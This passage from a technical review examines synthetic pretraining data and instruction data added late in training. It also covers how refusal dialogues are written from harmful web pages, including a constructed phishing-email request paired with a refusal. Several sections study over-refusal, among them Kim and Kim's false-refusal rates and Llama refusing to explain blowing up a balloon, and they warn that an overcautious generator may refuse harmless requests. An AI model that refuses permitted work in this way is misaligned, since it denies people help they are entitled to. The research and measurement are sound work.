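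Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used the same small model, Gemma 3 1B, to rewrite the same web pages in different formats. For each format they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on twelve benchmarks. Word problems with worked solutions scored highest, at 15.31, followed by question-answer pairs at 14.58. The best ordinary web corpus scored 13.77, above both condensed versions of the pages (13.17) and versions in the style of Wikipedia (13.14). Repeated runs varied by less than half a point, so the format itself affects the scores.

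They then kept the word-problem format and changed the size of the generator. The score was 13.80 with 270 million parameters and 15.31 with 1 billion, but only 14.76 with 27 billion. Larger generators also helped little or not at all when the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) likewise found that larger generators do not necessarily produce better data. Datology AI, a company that curates training data, did see its data improve as the generator grew from 1 to 3 billion parameters, but the gains began to level off at 8 billion.

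The generator's model family mattered more than its size. Averaged over four formats, data from SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, scored 16.55, while data from five other families scored between 14.49 and 15.54. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) also found larger differences between families than between sizes. A developer who uses generators from different families to compare two methods can therefore mistake the generator's effect for the method's.

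Tests by Niklaus and colleagues also cast doubt on training with pairs alone. Rewritten FAQs scored 13.12 by themselves and 14.45 when mixed with web text. SYNTH scored only 10.03 in the same tests, although it had done well in its developers' own. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports that models learned no faster from rephrased text alone than from web text, but at larger data budgets they reached the same loss five to ten times faster with a mixture that was one third rephrased text.

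Part of this disagreement probably comes from the tests. Niklaus and colleagues used prompts that call for a short completion. *FineInstructions* warns that models trained only on its pairs write long answers and assign low probabilities to short ones, so some standard tests don't suit them. Its team also expects ordinary pretraining to do better at predicting raw text. So whether pairs can replace web text depends partly on whether the developer wants an assistant or a general text predictor.

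### The cost of generation

Cheng and colleagues needed about one day on a single A100 processor to generate pairs for a billion tokens of raw text. A fifth of their corpus therefore took about 20 processor-days, and tuning the synthesizer took another eight. Training the 500-million-parameter model took 40 processor-days. Making the data took about 70% as much processor time as training that model, but a developer can reuse the pairs to train larger models.

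Smaller generator models need less compute. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens with SmolLM2 in about 14,700 processor-hours on newer H100 chips. They estimate that an earlier data set of 400 billion tokens, written by a 70-billion-parameter model, took around 352,000 processor-hours. *FineInstructions* reduces compute further by not generating copied passages in full. Its model writes only the first and last few words of a passage with a marker between them, and a program fills in the rest.

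### Answers that the page does not support

Human reviewers found 75.5% of the answers accurate in a check of the general web data from Cheng and colleagues. If that rate holds throughout, about 49 million of the 200 million pairs have inaccurate answers. In one published example, a question about a paper on how companies communicate with customers online is what may happen after the paper is downloaded. The answer marked correct is "It can be read online." The paper's abstract, which is the source text, doesn't support that choice over the others, and another of the four options, that it can be read offline, fits at least as well. Training on many such pairs teaches a model to choose answers without evidence.

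Copying answers from the page leaves less room for invention, but it also carries over the page's faults. In one published example from *FineInstructions*, the pipeline matched an email exchange about flossing among people with diabetes with the question "what effects does diabetes have?" The answer lists gum disease, dry mouth and tooth loss, and reproduces the emails' misspellings. It is faithful to the emails but leaves out the effects of diabetes on the rest of the body. The judge model rates whether an answer addresses the question, so a fluent partial answer can pass.

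The SYNTH team reduced this risk by starting from a more accurate source, a set of Wikipedia articles. When their 600-million-parameter model described subjects from those articles, 79.3% of its checkable claims were correct, compared with 65.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on over 200 times as many tokens. The benefit is limited to subjects the articles cover. A larger SYNTH model was right 82% of the time on those subjects and 62% on others.

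### Narrow questions and repeated phrasing

*FineInstructions* used 4.3 million of its 18 million templates to make about 1.08 billion pairs. No single template accounts for more than 0.09% of the pairs, but the sources are unevenly represented. About half of the pairs come from templates based on GooAQ, a collection of search queries that supplied only 14% of the original queries. Stack Exchange, a network of technical forums, supplied nearly half of the original queries but at most 1% of the pairs. *FineInstructions* reports that complex templates were hard to match and fill. Only 0.58% of the pairs concern mathematics and 0.25% concern code, so a developer who wants a model to program better would need other data. Only 6.42% ask for a task, such as writing a critique, rather than for information.

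A generator that repeats the same patterns can narrow the data further. Niklaus and colleagues used several models to turn web pages into word problems and examined 10,000 outputs from each. Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its outputs with "Problem:". SmolLM2 followed instructions less reliably, and in a smaller sample only 68% of its problems had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen 3's. Models trained on SmolLM2's data nevertheless performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the data's greater variety, but SmolLM2's fine-tuning had also included rewriting tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

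*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* describes a way to generate responses that keep a post-trained model's way of responding but suppress its knowledge from pretraining. At each step, the method favours tokens that have a high probability under the post-trained model and a low one under its pretrained version. Models learned to follow instructions better from these responses in all nine combinations of generator and student. The paper covers fine-tuning data, but the idea could also apply to pretraining and mid-training data. The method would presumably keep refusals too, because post-training usually teaches them.

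### How a generator's refusals get in

Rewritten web pages can contain refusals, just as general instruction sets can. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages with assistant models and did not filter them by topic, so a model asked to turn a page on forging prescriptions into an FAQ might have refused.

The other two methods leave less room for this. Cheng and colleagues made their synthesizer by tuning a base model, not an assistant, on comprehension questions. *FineInstructions* removed harmful queries before making templates and required 80% of each answer to come from the page, so a refusal in the generator's own words would fail that rule.

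Because of these safeguards, a model trained on such pairs sees few harmful requests and few unanswered questions. The SYNTH team noticed the second problem in their own design. If every question comes from a passage that contains its answer, the model learns to always answer. They therefore made 20% of the queries in their main question-answer set absurd, ambiguous or otherwise unanswerable, and paired them with a refusal, correction or hedge.

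Their largest model declined to describe 67% of subjects outside its training articles, while OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, declined 7%. However, OLMoE's training data probably covered many more of those subjects. The team also did not train a version of their model without the unanswerable queries, so the effect of those queries is uncertain. These refusals concern missing knowledge and faulty questions. To teach models to refuse harmful requests, Maini and colleagues started from harmful web pages.

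## What does instruction data late in training change?

Good instruction data is scarce compared with web text, so developers tend to save it for annealing, where a small set can fill a large share of the mixture. For example, ten billion tokens of question-answer pairs make up 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token run but 10% of a 100-billion-token annealing phase. Adding instruction data at this stage can raise benchmark scores substantially, as with Bilibili's Index-1.9B, which averages 64.92 on six benchmarks, while an otherwise matching version trained without instruction data averages 50.61. Part of that gap probably comes from practice with the test format, and Bilibili did not check how much of the gap remains after fine-tuning.

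### Why scarce data goes last

Little training follows the text near the end of a run, so little can undo its effect, but the falling learning rate makes that effect smaller. Researchers have tested both influences, though not on instruction data. *Straight to Zero* (2025), like Dremov and colleagues, measured finished models' loss on their own training batches. Models fitted the last batches especially closely when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak. When the rate fell to zero, the loss was lowest on batches slightly before the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested whether this loss curve also shows where to put good data, by retraining models with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run each time. The best result came from the tenth where the curve was lowest. If the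 learning rate drops in steps, that point can lie well before the end.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests late placement most directly. The researchers trained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematical text. For each percentage, they kept the number of mathematics tokens fixed and changed only their position. Some runs put all the mathematics at the end, with no web text mixed in, while others introduced it earlier, mixed with web text. The earlier mixture gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this continued training, but putting all the mathematics at the end worked best when the rate stayed constant.

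For example, suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the tokens and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. In a pure final phase, the mathematics occupies the last tenth of the steps, where the learning rate averages 5% of its peak. In an even mixture with web text, it occupies the last fifth, where the rate averages 10%, so the model learns from the same tokens at twice the average rate. With a constant learning rate, spreading the mathematics out doesn't have this benefit, and the model sees some of it less recently.

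The best schedules in the study kept the learning rate high when mathematics data was added and lowered it only near the end. In all 19 series of runs, the best decay covered 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics. A short decay still helps because it reduces the noise that individual batches add to the weights. The pattern also held for a larger mixture-of-experts model, and when code replaced mathematics.

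Li and colleagues began adding instruction data to Index-1.9B when the learning rate began to decay, while Lidin and colleagues raised the learning rate again at the start of Covenant-72B's annealing phase and then lowered it quickly. If the results for mathematics carry over to instruction data, Li and colleagues would have done better to add the data somewhat before the decay.

Ordinary text in the last phase can help a model learn the specialised data as well as prevent forgetting. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mixing the right amount of general text into the final stage lowered the loss on the specialised data. The web text that made up 25% of Covenant-72B's annealing mixture may therefore have helped the model learn the other 75%.

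### Seven percent instruction data in Index-1.9B

Li and colleagues published their report in July 2026, but the model is older, and the newest models in their comparison date from 2024. Their experiment is still unusually clean because its two training branches differed only in whether they included instruction data. Both branches started from the same checkpoint in the constant-learning-rate phase and ran for 50,000 steps as the learning rate decayed. One trained on natural text, with extra weight on books, papers, encyclopedias and professional writing. The other trained on the same mixture plus 7% instruction data.

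The table shows this comparison alongside the one between the released models, Index-1.9B-Pure and Index-1.9B. CMMLU and C-Eval are Chinese exams, ARC consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Branch without | Branch with 7% | Gap | Index-1.9B-Pure | Index-1.9B | Gap |
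|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 | +7.5 | 46.24 | 52.53 | +6.3 |
| CMMLU | 42.35 | 49.79 | +7.4 | 45.19 | 52.79 | +7.6 |
| C-Eval | 43.61 | 52.41 | +8.8 | 46.53 | 57.01 | +10.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.75 | 59.57 | +16.8 | 41.97 | 65.15 | +23.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 61.61 | 78.86 | +17.3 | 61.10 | 81.35 | +20.3 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 | −5.4 | 62.63 | 80.69 | +18.1 |
| Average of these six | 49.55 | 58.27 | +8.7 | 50.61 | 64.92 | +14.3 |
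| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 | +16.1 | 12.59 | 28.20 | +15.6 |
| HumanEval | 12.20 | 18.29 | +6.1 | 12.20 | 18.90 | +6.7 |

Li and colleagues stress the gain of about 7 points on MMLU, but ARC and GSM8K changed more than twice as much. MMLU can also rise by that much without a change in the data. During the constant-rate phase, it went from about 26 to about 33 between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, and the team could not explain why.

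HellaSwag scores fell by 5 points in the two-branch experiment but rose by 18 in the released pair. This accounts for about 70% of the difference between the average gains, which were 8.7 points in the experiment and 14.3 in the released pair. Li and colleagues don't comment on it. The released models had a decay phase twice as long, and they may differ from each other in more than the decay mixture because Bilibili filtered the corpus for Index-1.9B-Pure. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what instruction data does.

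### Knowledge or familiarity with the test?

To score a base model on a multiple-choice test, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. For ARC and HellaSwag, Li and colleagues scored answers in two ways and reported whichever score was higher.

One example is a question about which gas plants absorb from the air. The first method puts the text of each option after the question and compares how well the model predicts "oxygen" and "carbon dioxide". Any model trained on enough biology text can do well. The second method lists the options with letters in the prompt and compares the probabilities of the letters, so the model must also match the correct answer to its letter, "B". Examples of this matching are common in instruction datasets but rare in web text.

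Reporting the higher score therefore favours a model with instruction data, because both scoring methods work for it and perhaps only one works for its twin. Li and colleagues give only the higher score, so readers can't tell whether the published gap compares a letter score with a text score. Other rows in their comparison suggest that the scoring method can change results a lot. They tested OLMo-7B and Amber-7B themselves and got 27% and 28% on ARC-Easy, barely above guessing. For OpenLLaMA, Falcon and MPT models of the same size, they copied scores of 70% to 73% from the developers' reports. These models probably don't differ that much in their knowledge of school science.

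Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) describe the underlying problem in *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence*. Training on the test task means training a model on the kind of question that a benchmark contains. If only one of two models has had this training, the two are hard to compare.

The Index results partly fit this account. For the three exams, Li and colleagues put five solved questions in the prompt, which shows a model the format, and the two branches differed by 7 to 9 points. For ARC they gave no examples, and the gap was about 17 points. HellaSwag doesn't fit, since they gave no examples there either and the branch with instruction data did worse.

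Lidin and colleagues annealed Covenant-72B on a mixture with about 27% instruction data, and its MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1 over that phase. Its scores on the other six benchmarks, including ARC and HellaSwag, moved by less than a point, some up and some down. By default, the test software they used compares answer letters on MMLU and the text of the options on ARC, so this pattern would be expected if the annealing mainly taught the model to answer by letter. But Lidin and colleagues did not train a second branch without instruction data, and the mathematics and code in the mixture could also have helped on MMLU, which covers many more subjects than ARC.

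Learning to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter cannot explain the gains on GSM8K and HumanEval, where the model writes out a solution or a program. With 7% instruction data, the GSM8K score more than doubled. Setting out a calculation step by step is partly a format and partly a skill, since the steps help the model reach the right answer. Li and colleagues don't itemise the 7%, so it may also have included GSM8K's own training problems.

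Fine-tuning both Index models on the same practice questions and testing them again could separate the effect of practice from ability. Li and colleagues built their chat model only from the version with instruction data, but they released the other version, Index-1.9B-Pure, as a control, so others could run the comparison. Until someone does, the 14-point gap is a poor estimate of how much more the model with instruction data knows or can do.

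### Start time and mixture share

A developer who decides to add instruction data late in a run might use a larger share of it to make up for the delay. Liu and colleagues tested this approach with code. They pretrained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on 128 billion tokens, introducing code between 12 and 105 billion tokens into the run and making it 10% to 80% of the mixture. They then fine-tuned the models on Python and measured the loss.

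An 80% share of code gave the best result with the earliest start, but did much worse than a 10% share when the code started at 105 billion tokens. Raising the share to compensate for a late start also failed. Loss was worse with 20% code starting at 63 billion tokens than with 10% starting at 42 billion, and worse still with 30% starting at 84 billion. These runs work out to roughly 13, 9 and 13 billion tokens of code respectively, so the later starts did worse despite having more code.

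Liu and colleagues suggest that a model loses plasticity, the capacity to adapt to a new kind of text, as training goes on. A simpler explanation is that much of this apparent loss may come from the learning rate schedule. They used a cosine schedule, and if it ended at zero, the rate at 105 billion tokens was about 8% of its peak. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, a constant rate was enough to make late, concentrated data the best choice.

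Their broader account is that mid-training works as a bridge between web text and the fine-tuning data. They derive a bound on how much fine-tuning can damage the model's ability to predict web text:

increase in web-text loss ≤ −η Σ ∇J_P · ∇J_T + L η (J_T(start) − J_T(best))

Here J_P is the loss on web text, J_T is the loss on the fine-tuning data, η is the learning rate and L measures how sharply the web-text loss can curve. The first term is smaller when reducing either loss moves the weights in the same direction. The second is smaller when the model starts with a low loss on the fine-tuning data, as it does after suitable mid-training. Liu and colleagues estimated a mixture's suitability by how much closer its token frequencies were to those of the fine-tuning data than web text's were. For the smallest models, this measure correlated strongly (0.87) with the improvement.

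Instruction data had much less effect than code or mathematics by this standard. In the 1-billion-parameter model, code in mid-training lowered the loss after Python fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, and mathematics lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. The instruction data, Flan, made up 5% of the mixture and changed the loss by no more than 0.002 on any of the four fine-tuning sets, including LIMA, a small set of general instructions. But the model trained on only about 2 billion tokens of Flan, which entered the mixture about two thirds of the way through pretraining.

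Kodama and Oda (2026), in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, used far more instruction data. They continued training four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, using a pool of more than 90 billion tokens of English and Japanese instructions, and varied the share of instructions in the training data from 0% to 100%. A GPT-4o model graded conversations on MT-Bench, a set of everyday requests. Scores rose with the share of instructions, both before and after SFT. The largest gain came between 0% and 20%, and scores levelled off between 80% and 100%. These shares would suit a developer who wants a chat model, but MT-Bench does not measure how well a model still predicts ordinary text.

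The language of the instructions mattered too. Three of the four models got worse at English as the instructions became entirely Japanese. The fourth, which had trained on equal amounts of both languages from the start, kept its overall English score. But on English reasoning, all four scored about 0.5 to 1 point lower out of 10 with only Japanese instructions than with an even mixture. English-only instructions did not help English much, and they lowered most scores compared with the mixture.

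Kodama and Oda also divided the instructions into code, mathematics, reasoning and everything else. Giving half the tokens to reasoning beat an even split in seven of eight comparisons, four of them statistically significant. For code, mathematics and reasoning, raising the category's share to 50% improved scores in that category, but raising it to 100% usually didn't improve them further. Some developers fill the annealing phase with solved mathematics problems, which may reduce performance elsewhere for little extra gain in mathematics.

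### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Higher scores for a base model would matter little if ordinary post-training produced them anyway. Kodama and Oda's results suggest that SFT does not close the gap by itself, at least at the scale they used. They fine-tuned every model on the same one million examples. The models whose continued training had contained only raw text improved enormously in this stage, but from almost nothing:

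| Test, after SFT | Raw text only | Instructions, even split |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, English | 13% | 29% |
| GSM8K, English | 8% | 37% |
| MT-Bench coding, English, out of 10 | 2.82 | 4.65 |

Code scores depended mostly on the instruction data used before SFT, while MT-Bench scores for mathematics and reasoning kept improving during SFT. GSM8K scores hardly changed, probably because the benchmark's training problems were already in the instruction pool. The comparison is also uneven because the raw-text models had much less instruction data in total. The SFT set contained about 0.4 billion tokens of responses, a tiny fraction of the instruction pool.

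*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) also followed models through reinforcement learning. The NVIDIA team trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One had no added reasoning data. In the other three, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the tokens from the beginning. One of the three used a large, varied set that NVIDIA publishes, another used a smaller set of 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with long reasoning, and the third used both. The team then fine-tuned all four models on the smaller set and took two of them through reinforcement learning.

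| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 | 37.92 |
| Small, high-quality set | 54.98 | 37.33 | |
| Large, varied set | 64.09 | 46.70 | |
| Both sets | 64.07 | 50.95 | 56.66 |

The benchmarks get harder after pretraining, so scores are comparable only within a column. Akter and colleagues describe the advantage as widening at each stage, but that is hard to judge because the benchmarks change. After reinforcement learning, the last stage, the advantage was still large on the 2024 AIME competition, where the model with both sets scored 45.2% and the model without reasoning data scored 12.3%. The gap was much smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the scores were 31.7% and 28.2%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing.

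Some of the final gap may again come from how well the models apply their knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the model without reasoning data averaged 47.1% on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, with five examples in the prompt. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 38.9% under a different test procedure. The model with both sets went from 54.5% to 64.9%. Reasoning training seldom erases that much scientific knowledge, so the first model probably still had the knowledge but failed to produce acceptable answers.

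Akter and colleagues also tried doubling the SFT data for the model pretrained without reasoning data. It reached 34.01, still below the weakest of the other three. They conclude that later training cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. However, the other models had 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining alone, while the normal SFT run used 4.8 million examples. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, doubling that gives only 96 billion tokens. The experiment is good evidence that a lot of reasoning data in pretraining helps the finished model, but weaker evidence that the same data would have helped less if it were added later.

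Another of their findings has a similar weakness. Adding the small set to the large one made no difference after pretraining but brought 4 points after SFT. The team interprets this as a latent benefit, but the small set was also the SFT set, so the model had simply trained on it more.

Their comparison of SFT sets shows that the best choice of data depends on the training stage. The large, varied set was more useful in pretraining but did badly as SFT data. The three models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 31.5 after fine-tuning on the varied set, compared with 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small set. Only instruction following was better with the varied set. A developer who reuses an SFT set unchanged in pretraining, or a pretraining set unchanged in SFT, may therefore choose the wrong data.

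*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment with the control that Akter and colleagues lacked. The team kept the total amount of music text fixed and moved part of it from post-training into pretraining. Right after post-training, the models with more early exposure were worse at predicting music text, but they retained more of what they had learned about music when the team then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. In a second set of runs, the team added music text to pretraining without removing any from post-training. The loss right after post-training barely changed, and retention again improved.

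A developer who tests a model only at the end of post-training could therefore miss the benefit of early data. Loss on music text is very different from instruction following, and the experiment did not involve reinforcement learning. But retention is the most important property for refusals because further fine-tuning can erode them, so the timing of safety data may matter even when it makes no difference to a newly finished model.

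## How are refusal dialogues for pretraining written?

Maini and colleagues wrote refusals deliberately, unlike the stray ones that get into instruction data by accident. Starting from web pages that developers would normally delete, they turned the worst into the dialogues of RefuseWeb, then turned those dialogues into the articles of Moral Education. They tested few of their choices separately, so the best evidence on how to word a refusal comes from fine-tuning experiments.

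### Scoring pages for harm

The pages come from FineWeb, a public web corpus. A language model gives each page a whole-number score from 0 to 5 and a short reason, such as "hate speech". The score is the highest level that applies, so a page with ten mild swear words still scores 1.

| Score | Typical content | What Maini and colleagues made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept as it was |
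| 1 | Mild swearing, a casual mention of alcohol | Rewritten as lessons, podcasts or conversations (SafeWeb) |
| 2 | Minor insults, mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer | Same as for 1 |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence | Same as for 1 |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to crime | Refusal dialogues (RefuseWeb), then articles (Moral Education) |
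| 5 | Violent threats, instructions for crimes, published personal data | Same as for 4 |

The scale measures how unsuitable a page is for a general audience, not how much it would help someone do harm. A rant full of slurs and a guide to stealing card numbers can both score 4 or more, but only the guide contains something a criminal would ask for. To turn the rant into a dialogue, the generator has to generate a request that fits, perhaps for an abusive message.

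Two classifiers score each page. Qwen 2.5-7B, an assistant model from Alibaba, applies the written scale. The other classifier is a much smaller embedding model with an added classification layer. Maini and colleagues trained it on 30,000 web pages and 9,000 toxic examples from 4chan and two public collections. Because most web pages score 0, they gave the unsafe examples extra weight in the loss.

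Maini and colleagues then took the higher of the two scores, so a page with a 1 from one classifier and a 4 from the other counted as a 4. This catches more harmful pages, but it also keeps the false alarms of both classifiers. When they compared the combined score with scores from GPT-4o-mini, the combined score rated too many harmless pages as harmful.

Some of the rejected models made strange mistakes. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. The article opened with a joke about the sun. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets, citing "illegal activity".

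In ordinary filtering, a false alarm means the developer loses one harmless page. It can do more damage here, because the generator has to base a harmful request on a harmless page. It might invent something harmful, or it might write a dialogue that refuses a harmless request, such as one about sunglasses. Maini and colleagues describe no later check that would remove such a dialogue from RefuseWeb.

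### From page to dialogue to article

For each page that scored 4 or 5, Maini and colleagues instructed a language model to write a conversation between a user and an assistant. The user asks for something that contains the problematic elements of the page. The prompt suggests categories such as harassment, hacking, physical harm, fraud, disinformation and privacy violations. The assistant's reply has to follow five rules:

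1. Acknowledge the request without judging the person.
2. State clearly that it cannot fulfil the request.
3. Explain briefly what is wrong with it.
4. Suggest a constructive alternative, if there is one.
5. Stay respectful throughout.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct turned the dialogues into paragraphs or short articles to make the Moral Education set. It had to write in the third person, use headings, and focus on the ethical principle instead of the particular request. The results were meant to look like pages from an educational website or an ethics blog.

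The following example is constructed and does not come from either data set.

| Stage | Constructed text |
|---|---|
| Source page | A forum post: "Easy money. Email everyone that their parcel is stuck and they owe £2 for redelivery. Nobody checks over two quid, and now you have their card number." |
| Dialogue | The user writes, "Write an email from a delivery company asking for £2 to release a parcel. There is no parcel, I just want the card numbers." The assistant replies, "I see you want a message that people will act on quickly, but I can't write this one. It would trick people into giving away their card details, and they could lose far more than £2. I could help you write a notice about how to spot these emails instead." |
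| Article | "**Small fees, big losses.** A false message about a delivery fee exploits the trust that people place in familiar companies. The sum may be tiny, but the sender can use the card details to take much more. Honest communication means never pretending to be someone else to get money or information." |

The assistant's first sentence covers the first two rules, its second sentence gives the reason, and its third offers an alternative. The article keeps the reason but drops the request and the refusal. The generator wrote the article from the dialogue rather than the forum post, so any mistake in the dialogue can carry over.

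Maini and colleagues also replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations. The example could become a conversation in which a student asks and a teacher declines. They did this while tokenizing the text, so anyone who trains on the downloadable dialogues may have to repeat the step.

### Dialogue or prose

A refusal dialogue trains a model on what to write after a harmful request, but a base model often gets harmful text as an unfinished document with no request in it. Maini and colleagues tested their base models this way by converting harmful requests into openings for the models to continue. An article about fraud resembles such a document more than a dialogue does. Developers could also put the moral lesson inside the harmful document, as a first-person reflection.

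Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Adding the dialogues lowered it by 8.5 percentage points, and then adding the articles lowered it by another 5.1. The researchers nevertheless say the articles brought the largest gain. They added the articles to a mixture that already contained the dialogues, so the experiment doesn't show how well articles work alone. It also doesn't show whether more dialogues would have worked just as well.

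### Stock refusals or reasons

RefuseWeb's replies contain both a refusal and a reason for it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested the two parts separately, in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They fine-tuned the base versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. The requests stayed the same in every run, but the form of the responses changed.

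A response could consist of a stock statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", an explanation of the harm, or both. Kim and Kim also varied where the statement appeared and how specific the explanation was. For a request about making counterfeit money, a specific explanation would be that counterfeiting is illegal, and a general one would be that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

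They then tested the models on harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) and on harmless ones that sound harmful (XSTest-Safe and OKTest). The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied. Lower is better in the first two result columns, and higher is better in the last two.

| Responses in the safety data | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest-Safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
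| Statement, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement in the middle of the reasons | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Reasons, then statement | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| General reasons | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

RefuseWeb's rules put the refusal statement first and the reasons after it, and this order caused the most false refusals. With reasons alone, Llama complied with 71% of the harmless requests in XSTest-Safe, up from 39%, and Mistral-7B complied with 75%, up from 49%.

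Removing the statement made both models slightly less safe. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. On AdvBench, Llama stayed at 2%, but Mistral rose from 1% to 4%. On four harder benchmarks, which include jailbreak prompts, reasons alone did about as well as reasons with a statement. The average attack success rates were 20% and 21% for Llama, and 15% and 16% for Mistral. Statements alone did worst, at 25% and 27%.

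Kim and Kim argue that stock statements encourage a model to react to alarming words instead of meaning. After training on both statements and reasons, Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it explained how to blow up the balloon but still did not help with blowing up a house. A stock statement is the same for every harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it from a phrase like "blow up", but it has to use more of the request to predict a specific reason.

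The same pattern might appear in pretraining, but Kim and Kim tested under very different conditions. Their models had already finished pretraining, and a fifth of their examples were safety examples. Reasons alone also reduced false refusals when Kim and Kim put the examples in the prompt without training the model, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to fine-tuning.

The available pretraining results show no large increase in false refusals. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics and found that safety pretraining did not seem to make models less helpful, although their introduction mentions "modest impacts" from over-refusal. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reused both data sets and tested ordinary requests. Its models complied slightly more often when the safety data was added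 early in pretraining. But the models in both studies also trained on other safety data, including the rewritten pages, so neither result isolates the effect of RefuseWeb's wording.

Pretraining may also weaken the influence of stock phrases. Once a model gives each token of a familiar refusal a probability of 95%, the loss per token is about 0.05, and the model learns little from further copies. Most of the remaining training signal would then come from the request, the reasons, and the first words of the reply, where the model must predict whether a refusal follows. A developer could test the value of the refusal statement by deleting it from every RefuseWeb dialogue and training a second model. The edited replies would resemble the Moral Education articles, except that each would follow a request.

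### Who writes the refusals

In another post-training experiment, Li and colleagues compared refusals written by people with refusals written by the model itself. They used direct preference optimisation to train the chat version of Index-1.9B, with a refusal as the preferred response to each unsafe request. In one version, the refusals came from a human-written collection. In the other, the fine-tuned model wrote them after a system prompt told it to refuse.

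The human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget some of what it had learned. The model's own refusals did not have these side effects, so Li and colleagues used them for the final model. They attribute the difference to perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model and is calculated from the average loss L per token:

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The human-written refusals had a high perplexity under the fine-tuned model, so training towards them required a larger change than training towards the model's own refusals, which it could already produce when prompted.

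Li and colleagues don't report the refusal rates, and their published example suggests another explanation for their result. In the example, a user asks how to create a computer virus. The human-written response apologises, says it cannot answer for now and invites another question. The model-written response explains the damage that viruses cause and suggests ways to protect a computer. If the rest of the collection looks similar, the human-written refusals may have done worse because they lacked reasons, as Kim and Kim's results would predict, rather than because people wrote them. A fair test of authorship would use human-written refusals that also give reasons.

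A model at the start of pretraining can't yet write a sentence, so developers have to get refusals from another model or an earlier version of the same one. By mid-training, the model could write refusals if given a few examples in the prompt, but they might be poor. The perplexity argument also matters less early in pretraining, when nearly every text is unexpected and the model has little to forget.

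The choice of generator could still matter, because its standard for what counts as harmful can carry over into the dialogues. Maini and colleagues found that Llama models often gave harmless pages a score of 4 or 5, and chose Qwen for scoring instead. But they used Llama to write the Moral Education articles. According to Sam and colleagues, the pipeline for the refusal dialogues resembled the one for rewriting milder pages, which also used a Llama model. An overcautious generator might add warnings to harmless subjects or decline to write the user's request. Screening the dialogues with a different model would catch some of these cases.

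### Speaker names and chat templates

Maini and colleagues changed the speakers' names to make the dialogues more diverse and realistic. They did not train a comparison model with fixed names, so the benefit is uncertain. Varied names could stop a model from associating refusal only with the word "Assistant", which would help if the finished model used a chat template with different labels. But they could also lead the model to write refusals for any character. For example, if a novelist asked a base model to continue a scene between two swindlers, one of them might decline to take part.

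RefuseWeb's dialogues enter pretraining as ordinary text, without a change to the loss. Leaving out a chat template's special tokens avoids a problem that Ettinger and colleagues had with Olmo 3, whose base models kept emitting those tokens. Because the loss is unchanged, the model also learns to predict the harmful requests. This probably adds little danger when the user asks for a scam email, because the request doesn't include the email. A request that quotes instructions from the source page would be riskier. Developers could mask the loss on the request, but this would complicate the training setup.

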